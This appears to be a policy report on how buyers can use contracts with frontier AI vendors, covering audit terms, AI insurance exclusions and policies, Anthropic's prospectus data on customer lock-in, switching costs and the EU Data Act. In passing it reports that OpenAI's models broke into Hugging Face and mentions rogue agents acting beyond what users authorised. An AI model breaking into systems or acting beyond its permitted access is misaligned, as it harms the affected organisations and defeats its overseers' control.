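A vendor that has signed DORA terms for a bank can't easily tell a hospital or a manufacturer that the same terms are unworkable. Most of the cost lies in drafting the terms and setting up the process behind them, and the vendor has already paid it. The vendor could still fairly say that the terms cost money and that banks accept higher prices because they have no choice. A buyer outside finance could ask for the vendor's financial-services addendum and replace the references to financial supervisors.

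Audits are the main exception, because the burden on the vendor grows with each auditor. DORA deals with this by letting the parties agree on other forms of assurance when an audit would affect other customers' rights, and by allowing a pool of auditors. For financial companies with fewer than ten staff and little revenue, the parties can hand the audit right to an independent organisation that the vendor appoints, and the customer can ask that organisation for information at any time. This arrangement closely resembles a single outside evaluator serving every customer.

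The precedent is weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities, because DORA doesn't require banks to ask for them. A vendor that lets a bank inspect its data centre hasn't agreed that a customer may end the contract if the vendor skips a test for dangerous biological capabilities. Banks are in the best position to ask for that right, since they are already negotiating an addendum and have to plan for ending the contract anyway. One sentence in the addendum could give them much of it: "For the purposes of the Customer's termination rights, a weakness in the Vendor's risk management includes a material failure to carry out the tests in its published safety framework."

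## Insurance requirements and the 2026 exclusions for generative AI

Supply contracts often require the supplier to carry insurance so that it can pay if its work harms someone. A buyer could ask a frontier vendor to insure against harm from its models, hoping that the insurer would demand better safeguards. But in 2026 many US insurers sought permission to exclude generative AI from their ordinary policies, and the specialised policies on sale offered very little cover relative to a frontier vendor's revenue.

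### What an insurance clause says

An insurance clause lists the types of cover the supplier must hold. General liability insurance pays for injuries, property damage and a few other harms, such as libel. Errors and omissions insurance pays when a supplier's mistake costs someone else money, and cyber insurance covers hacking and data leaks. Each type has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay for one claim or for all claims in a year, and the clause sets the lowest limit the supplier may carry.

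The supplier usually proves its insurance cover with a certificate, a short summary that may leave out important exclusions. The supplier also promises to warn the customer, often 30 days ahead, if the insurer is going to cancel the policy.

A version for a frontier vendor might read: "Vendor will maintain technology errors and omissions insurance of at least $50 million per claim, with no exclusion for artificial intelligence. Vendor will notify Customer within ten days of learning that its insurer will cancel the policy or add such an exclusion." Without the words about exclusions, the vendor could comply by buying a policy that pays nothing when a model causes harm. The insurance broker Gallagher similarly warns in *What construction companies should know* that an AI exclusion can affect whether a construction company complies with its contracts and qualifies for bids.

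### How insurance could improve safety

Businesses routinely turn away suppliers who can't prove they are insured, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. To win these customers, a vendor applies for a policy, and the insurer examines its test results, incident records and security. If the insurer finds weak safeguards, it can refuse cover or charge more, so the vendor improves them to get the policy or a lower premium. The insurer keeps checking because it will have to pay for any accident.

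Suppose an insurer quotes an annual premium of $3 million, or $2 million if the vendor runs its biological weapons filters on all traffic. An inspector checking that condition might have noticed the gap in Anthropic's filtering of contractors' chats.

Insurance can push a vendor to improve its safeguards only if the insurer can see those safeguards, the policy covers the harm, and the vendor cares about the premium. The vendor must also be legally liable, because liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes. Liability caps limit what most customers can claim, so the pressure would have to come mainly from claims by people who have no contract with the vendor.

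### The exclusions of January 2026

Verisk, an insurance data company, owns the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers. Three ISO forms that took effect in January 2026 let insurers exclude generative AI from liability policies. The table is based on the descriptions in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big I, an association of insurance agents.

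| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 01 26 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 01 26 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 01 26 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses". This definition covers Claude and ChatGPT, along with much simpler tools. If a pharmacy's chatbot recommended a dangerous dose and a customer fell ill, CG 40 47 would probably exclude the claim from the pharmacy's general liability cover.

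Insurers choose whether to add these forms to a policy. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. By April 2026 regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. But insurers that get permission may not use the exclusions, and AIG said it had no current plans to apply its own. In Insurance Journal's July article *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a Verisk executive who helped write the forms said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

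By November, Erin Kenneally was saying that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*). Her company aims to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if they think they need such evidence.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley's applies to directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies, and excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a plaintiff could leave the defendant without cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. These exclusions matter more to a frontier vendor's customers than the ISO forms do, because technology companies usually rely on errors and omissions insurance to cover faults in their products.

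Older policies that don't mention AI may still cover it, which is known as silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such policies. A company may not learn whether it has silent cover until it makes a claim. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

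### What OpenAI and Anthropic could buy

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) relays the report and adds that another person familiar with the policy put the figure significantly lower. Everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's potential losses from lawsuits. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker OpenAI used, said the insurance industry didn't yet have enough capacity to cover model providers.

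*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. A vendor might therefore be unable to meet a clause that required billions of dollars of cover.

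PYMNTS reports that OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own and fund. A captive could satisfy a clause that required only "insurance", but it wouldn't bring in an outsider with money at stake. A buyer who wants outside scrutiny should require an independent insurer, or at least an independent reinsurer that takes on part of the captive's risk.

### Policies written for AI failures

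A small market has developed to replace the cover that ordinary insurers are withdrawing. Most of the details below come from CSIS, and those on Testudo come from Big I.

| Product | What it covers | Reported limit or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | An AI system's performance falling below an agreed level | The insurer and customer agree the measure in advance |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false outputs and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
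| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million, for customers certified against AIUC-1 |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over AI outputs, including injury and copyright claims | Before its launch, it didn't plan to insure AI developers and vendors |
| AXA XL's cyber add-on | Data poisoning, infringement and violations of the EU AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |

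Most of these products cover the ordinary failures of a business that uses AI. Testudo promised customers no "invasive, time-consuming audits". This promise makes the policy easier to sell, but it removes the inspection that was supposed to improve safety.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that insurers advertise cover for specific problems, such as false outputs, declining accuracy and deepfakes. The comparison uses public descriptions, often marketing material, so it probably overstates what the policies would pay. A buyer should ask for the policy wording.

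### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC-1 is the clearest attempt to link insurance to safety testing. AIUC published it in 2025 and revises it every quarter. One of AIUC's founders was an early Anthropic employee and another was chief operating officer of METR, according to Fortune (2025).

To get a certificate, a company's AI agent must reach set scores in tests that outside evaluators repeat every quarter. The standard also prescribes safeguards against false outputs, such as filters that check answers against source material. Trout and colleagues contrast this with ISO 42001, which requires reliability testing but sets no pass mark and doesn't mention false outputs. ISO 42001 is a management standard from the International Organization for Standardization, a different body from Verisk's ISO.

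AIUC-1 covers businesses that deploy agents and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. A certificate for a customer-service agent built on Claude would show that the agent had passed its tests, but not whether Anthropic protects its model weights or tests new models for dangerous biological capabilities. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges this gap, and the acknowledgement is especially credible because the paper's lead author works for AIUC.

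### The argument for insurers as regulators

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have a financial reason to find out which safeguards work and to make customers adopt them. CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the US. It wants governments to improve incident data and license independent organisations to verify AI systems, so that insurers can set conditions instead of withdrawing coverage. Fathom, which developed the licensing idea, sponsored the CSIS paper.

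Both papers rely heavily on historical examples. In 1894, property insurers who were worried about electrical fires helped found Underwriters Laboratories, which wrote standards and tested equipment against them. Its mark became an informal condition of getting insurance, and electrical codes later required certified products. Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash ratings have influenced car design for decades.

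Nuclear power is a closer parallel because insurers had few accidents to learn from. Trout and colleagues write that nuclear insurers were rating incidents accurately by the 1970s, partly because they had their own engineers and inspected sites. A frontier vendor's insurer would need similar access, and could start with the reports of an embedded assessor such as METR. A vendor that already admits evaluators might therefore find insurance easier to get.

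Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Their ransom payments may even have helped finance more attacks. CSIS replies that cyber insurers lacked good data and ways to verify security, which governments could supply for AI. That is plausible, but an insurer with better data might still relax its conditions to win a large customer.

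### Why the market may not discipline frontier vendors

Insurers normally base prices on years of claims, but AI has produced few. EconoFact reports that they also lack reliable data on AI incidents. Tests can partly make up for the missing data, as they did for nuclear plants, but insurers can't test models that vendors don't let them access. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that limited access to frontier models left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

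A fault in one model could also cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day. Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and insurance works best when one customer's accident doesn't make another's more likely. They therefore advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. A bank whose agent runs on Claude would then be covered if it configured the agent badly, but perhaps not if Claude itself was at fault. Without detailed logs, it might be impossible to tell which had happened.

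The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. According to CSIS's summary, they argue that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and that a dedicated market will develop as it did for cyber risk. They may well be right about ordinary business claims, but catastrophic losses are different because the sums are so much larger.

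The next table compares several amounts of insurance cover with Anthropic's average daily revenue in the first half of 2026 (about $90 million) and with Trout and colleagues' scenario of a catastrophe that causes $100 billion in direct damage.

| Amount of cover | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | Share of a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million, Armilla's top limit | 7 hours | 0.025% |
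| $50 million, AIUC's top limit | 13 hours | 0.05% |
| $300 million, OpenAI's reported maximum | 3 days | 0.3% |
| $13.5 billion, the first two layers of US nuclear cover | 150 days | 13.5% |

Anthropic wouldn't delay a major release to get a lower insurance premium. Suppose a $50 million policy costs 5% of its limit, or $2.5 million a year, and excellent safeguards halve the price. Anthropic would save $1.25 million, which it earns in about 20 minutes. It could also go without the policy, since it can pay a $50 million claim itself. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) compared OpenAI's $300 million of insurance with the $60 billion it had raised from investors.

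However, a catastrophe could bankrupt even a wealthy vendor. Anthropic's entire revenue for those six months would cover only about 16% of a $100 billion loss, even if it had no other costs. Damage beyond what a company can pay costs its shareholders nothing, so the company has too little reason to prevent it.

For losses on this scale, Trout and colleagues propose a mutual insurer, in which frontier developers would insure one another. Each would have a reason to check the others' safeguards, because it would help pay for their accidents. Under the US nuclear scheme, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident and the industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, with government backing. Rival AI developers would be reluctant to share secrets with each other, so a mutual would need its own inspectors. One customer's contract can't create a mutual, but it could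 require the vendor to join if one were set up.

### What a buyer could ask for

It is unclear whether any contract with a frontier vendor requires AI-specific insurance. The insurance section in OpenAI's contract with California State University appears to use standard-form wording, so a buyer may have to argue for an AI-specific requirement without a precedent.

Buyers should probably ask for disclosure instead of a large minimum coverage limit, because they would learn more from it. The contract could require the vendor to disclose any AI exclusions in its insurance policies and to report within ten days if an insurer refuses to renew its cover because of safety concerns. The vendor should also state whether the insurer made the same change for its other customers, because an insurer's withdrawal from AI coverage in general reveals little about one vendor's safeguards.

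AI-specific cover makes more sense when the buyer contracts with a smaller company that builds products on a frontier model. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, became a named AIUC policyholder in February 2026. A buyer could ask such a supplier for an AIUC-1 certificate and a $25 million policy, and check whether the policy excludes failures of the underlying model.

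## Whether buyers can leave, on the evidence of Anthropic's prospectus

A vendor has little reason to accept a safety term from a buyer who will sign without it, so the buyer must be able to refuse the contract. It must also be able to leave after signing, because the most useful remedies for a broken safety promise reduce the vendor's revenue. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026, amended on November 2, offers unusually good evidence on this. Most of its customers seem free to leave at short notice, but except for a handful, losing any one of them would have little effect on Anthropic.

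### What customers have promised to spend

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from enterprises that pay for what they use. Kahn reports that much of this revenue has no long-term commitment, and that the contracts let customers cut their usage or terminate with little or no notice. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, likewise reports that many large customers have no long-term contract. If such a customer dislikes how Anthropic released a model, it can stop sending requests immediately without proving a breach.

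Some customers have committed to spend more. Anthropic reported $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations at the end of June. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that this measure combines deferred revenue with amounts under non-cancellable arrangements that Anthropic hasn't yet recognised as revenue. It had risen to $13.8 billion by the end of September, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

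That is a 28% rise in a quarter when revenue grew 47%. The June figure equalled about 85 days of revenue at the second quarter's pace, and the September figure about 75 days at the third quarter's pace. So despite Anthropic's push for multi-year deals, its sales grew faster than its customers' firm commitments. The measure may miss some lock-in, because accounting rules let companies leave out certain contracts of a year or less.

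Anthropic's promises to its suppliers are much firmer than its customers' promises to it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amended prospectus puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, five times the total customers have firmly promised to pay. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to want buyers to sign minimum commitments, and a buyer willing to sign one should ask for something besides a discount.

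### How much one customer matters

A customer that paid Anthropic $10 million in the first half of 2026 supplied about 0.06% of the company's $16.28 billion in revenue. Because Anthropic's revenue is growing, a customer spending a steady $5 million a quarter saw its share fall by almost three-quarters, from 0.11% in the first quarter to 0.03% in the third.

Franzen (*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026) and Rijo give Anthropic's customer counts for the year to September 30, when its revenue was about $35.3 billion.

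| Yearly spending | Customers at or above this level | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Customers needed to put 1% of revenue at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | More than 11,900 | 0.0003% | About 3,500 |
| $1 million | More than 1,900 | 0.003% | About 350 |
| $10 million | About 250 | 0.03% | About 35 |

Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, no customer exceeded 10%, but the top five together supplied about 25%, or an average of $1.7 billion each. Any of those five could probably get a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive about a safety term, but a hospital group spending $2 million a year could not get one on the strength of its spending.

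Smaller buyers would have to act together. The roughly 250 customers that each spend more than $10 million supply at least 30% of Anthropic's revenue, assuming that all but the top five spend only slightly more than that amount. If they all proposed the same clause, Anthropic would have to take it seriously. But competitors that jointly refuse to buy from a supplier may break antitrust law, so it is safer for a trade body to publish the clause and for each company to decide alone whether to insist on it.

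A customer's bargaining power also depends on how badly the vendor needs its business at the time. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity that, in the prospectus's words, "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If Anthropic loses a customer now, it can rent less of this short-term capacity. Once its long-term capacity comes online, Anthropic will have to pay for it whether or not anyone uses it, so each lost customer will hurt more. Buyers may therefore have more bargaining power in 2028 than they do now, unless they have already signed contracts that give it up.

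Outside model evaluators, whom Anthropic clearly needs, have obtained strong terms. Franzen reports that some of their agreements expose Anthropic to uncapped liability for specified claims by third parties. Anthropic's standard agreement, by contrast, caps nearly everything it could owe a customer. Evaluators have a special reason to ask for protection, since they deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour. But the contrast suggests that Anthropic will give up its cap for a counterparty it can't easily replace.

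### What a minimum commitment trades away

A buyer who makes a minimum commitment gives up the freedom to leave in return for a lower price. Suppose a hospital group would spend $2 million a year at list prices, and a vendor offers it 20% off if it commits to paying $1.6 million a year for three years. If the group stays and uses everything it pays for, it saves $1.2 million. If it leaves after the first year, it has saved $400,000 but still owes $3.2 million, so it is $2.8 million worse off than if it had paid list prices for that year.

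On these numbers, the commitment is worth taking if the group sees less than a 30% chance that it will want to leave after a year. Few buyers would put the chance of a serious safety failure at their vendor nearly that high, so a finance department that considers only the group's own money will take the discount. The public then loses an enforcer, at no expense to anyone in the negotiation.

A safety exit could restore the group's threat to leave at little cost to the vendor. The group would keep its discount but owe nothing further if the vendor broke a listed safety promise. If the vendor thinks it has a 2% chance of breaking one after the first year, the exit's expected cost to it is $64,000, a little over 1% of the contract's value. A vendor that refuses the term at that cost may be worried about the precedent, or may think a breach is more likely than it admits.

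An unrestricted right to leave would probably stop Anthropic from reporting the commitment to investors as non-cancellable, and Anthropic might object to any exit right on those grounds. A right to leave only if the vendor breaks its promise should be much less of a problem, since ordinary contracts already let customers terminate for breach.

Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its safety framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A buyer who signs a three-year order form in January 2027 would probably be committed through a period when Anthropic expects its models and their risks to change faster than before.

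Forrester, which sells advice to technology buyers, tells companies in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* to resist long-term contracts and consider several models. This is sound advice for a buyer whose usage is hard to predict. But a buyer that won't commit can't offer Anthropic what it wants most from them, so a large, stable customer might get more by offering a commitment with a safety exit.

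### What it costs to move

Leaving a vendor can be difficult even when the contract allows it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that Anthropic, itself a buyer, rents capacity in two data-centre clusters from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Cancelling is free on paper, but PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or between two and four months' fees, in duplicate capacity, reconfigured systems and slower service.

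A company that builds on a frontier model faces the same problem on a smaller scale, and some of what it has built is easier to move to another vendor than the rest.

| What the customer has built | What it can take along | What it has to redo or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The text | Wording that staff adjusted to one model's habits |
| Safety and quality tests | The questions and expected answers | Baseline results, because another model will fail in different places |
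| Fine-tuned models | The training examples | The adjusted model, which normally stays with the vendor |
| Agent tools | Connections that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic that its rivals also support | Agents that run on the vendor's own hosting and store their progress there |
| Staff habits | General skill in working with AI | Shared projects, saved instructions and shortcuts |
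| Cloud discounts | Credit towards a cloud spending commitment, if the new model is on the same cloud | The credit, if the new model is elsewhere |

Getting staff used to a replacement can be the largest part of the work of switching vendors. Sacra reports that Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. If half of them use it and each needs two hours to adjust, switching would take 470,000 hours of work.

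For a smaller customer, the contractual commitment may be a bigger obstacle to leaving than the work of moving. If the hospital group has 20 uses for the model and each takes an engineer three weeks to move, at $4,000 a week, the move costs $240,000. Paying both vendors for two months adds about $270,000. The total is roughly half a million dollars, less than a sixth of the $3.2 million that the group would owe on its commitment. The group could bear the expense of moving, but having to pay the commitment as well would probably keep it with the vendor whatever the vendor did.

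Buying Claude through a cloud marketplace makes it easier for a company to leave Anthropic but harder to leave the cloud provider. For example, a company that buys Claude through Google Cloud can switch to Google's Gemini models on the same platform, often without a new agreement or security review.

A buyer can also lose its choice of model without signing a new contract. Forrester expects Anthropic to use its capital to acquire software companies, embed Claude in their products and block other models. A company that had dropped Claude over a safety failure could then end up using it again through its accounting software. A contract with a software supplier should therefore require notice before the supplier changes the AI model in its product.

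### Whether customers switch, and why

Surveys suggest that companies often use several models but rarely abandon a vendor. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders. Only 11% had switched vendors in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to newer models from the same vendor and 23% had changed nothing. Menlo found that those who switched mostly wanted better performance rather than lower prices.

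Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers the same year and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. It also reported that switching was getting harder as companies built agents around particular models. In a follow-up survey of 100 executives in January 2026, about 80% had three or more model families in testing or production.

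These surveys have small samples and were run by firms with money in the market. Menlo's 11% is only about 16 people. The counts can also mislead, because five models may all come from one vendor, and a model family "in testing" may be an engineer's side project. A company can move its work quickly only if the second vendor's model has already passed the company's own tests for the same job.

None of these figures shows whether anyone left over safety, though the third quarter of 2026 offers a crude test. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, perhaps the worst public safety failure of the summer. Anthropic should have gained if business customers punished such failures, but *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in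 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter, and points to the practical quality of their models, data retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model, and possibly a seasonal dip.

This doesn't prove that customers ignored the intrusion. Anthropic also had problems, including the suspension of Fable 5 until July 1, and OpenAI might have done even better without the intrusion. But if many large customers moved for safety reasons, the effect was too small to outweigh model quality.

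Price had a more visible effect. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Customers had been worrying about cost for months. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% of respondents put their cost savings from AI below 10%. So Anthropic does make concessions when customers care about something and can switch to another vendor.

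A customer can also leave because its vendor starts competing with it. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal, according to Sacra, which cites a November 2026 Forbes report. This is encouraging in one respect, because it shows that a company whose product depends on a frontier model can change vendors when it has a strong enough reason.

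However, Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much in total. Some may have left, since the figure offsets departures against growth, but with growth this large Anthropic has little reason to fear a mass exit.

### When the vendor leaves

Vendors can also cut off buyers. In June 2025 Anthropic cut nearly all of the direct Claude capacity it supplied to Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting customers.

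Windsurf looked for capacity from other suppliers and promoted Google's Gemini to its users at a discount. Some users could no longer use Claude unless they paid Anthropic directly. The OpenAI deal collapsed the following month, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored access.

Anthropic had a commercial reason, and safety played no evident part. But the case matters here because a customer that enforces a safety term may annoy a vendor it depends on. A notice period for termination wouldn't have protected Windsurf if Anthropic could cut its capacity while the contract continued. The order form should therefore guarantee a minimum capacity and bar the vendor from reducing it, raising prices or ending the contract because the buyer exercised a right under the safety term. The vendor would still need an exception for emergencies and for customers who break the usage policy.

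Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Sacra reports. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, so Anthropic has far more revenue to lose by enforcing its rules against customers than it would if any ordinary customer enforced a safety term against it.

### What the EU Data Act changes

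In the EU, the Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives customers of "data processing services" a right to switch to another provider of the same type of service or to their own equipment. As adopted in 2023, it lets a provider require at most two months' notice and normally gives the provider 30 days after that to complete the switch. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider can take up to seven months.

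The law defines these services as on-demand network access to a shared pool of configurable and scalable computing resources. ChatGPT Enterprise probably qualifies, since the law is meant to cover software that customers use online. API access is less certain, though the customer seems to have the better case that it qualifies. A vendor could argue that the customer buys answers and configures no computing resources. The customer would reply that each request runs on shared servers whose capacity scales with demand, which is close to the definition.

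The right covers data the customer put in or generated by using the service, so the customer should be able to take prompts, outputs and fine-tuning examples when leaving. It excludes the vendor's trade secrets and intellectual property, so the vendor would normally keep the weights of a fine-tuned model.

The customer doesn't have to give a reason for switching, so it can leave over a safety failure without proving one. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching, but the law's definition of switching charges excludes early termination penalties. A European customer with $2 million left on its minimum commitment could therefore have a clear right to leave and still be billed for much or all of that sum. The law forbids obstacles to switching, so the customer could challenge a penalty high enough to be one, but a refund clause in the order form is much safer.

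### Whether a second vendor helps

Buying from two vendors makes a threat to leave more believable, because the buyer can move all or part of its work without a new contract or months of engineering. A bank that splits $10 million evenly between Anthropic and OpenAI could offer to shift $2 million a year to whichever first accepts a 72-hour notice clause for safety incidents. Each vendor would risk only part of its account, and the bank could keep its promise with little expense or effort.

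This works even though neither vendor's standard agreement contains such a clause, because the bank is rewarding a new term rather than choosing between existing ones. It fails if both vendors refuse, since moving money between them would then make no one safer. Splitting the account also halves the bank's spending with each vendor, which may lose it a volume discount.

The vendors differ in ways that buyers can use in contracts, such as how much freedom they give outside evaluators. A bank that values outside evaluation could give it a fixed weight when comparing bids, say 10 points out of 100, and tell both vendors in advance. Even if the points never decided the contract, a sales team that lost points would have to report back why.

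Buyers can also switch to models with downloadable weights. Sacra reports that American hosting companies sell access to Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on US servers and without keeping customers' data. Nobody can withdraw such a model from a customer that has its own copy, so it is a good fallback if a vendor cuts off access. But it is a poor answer to a safety failure, because the hosting company didn't train the model and can't guarantee how Moonshot tested it, and no one can recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.
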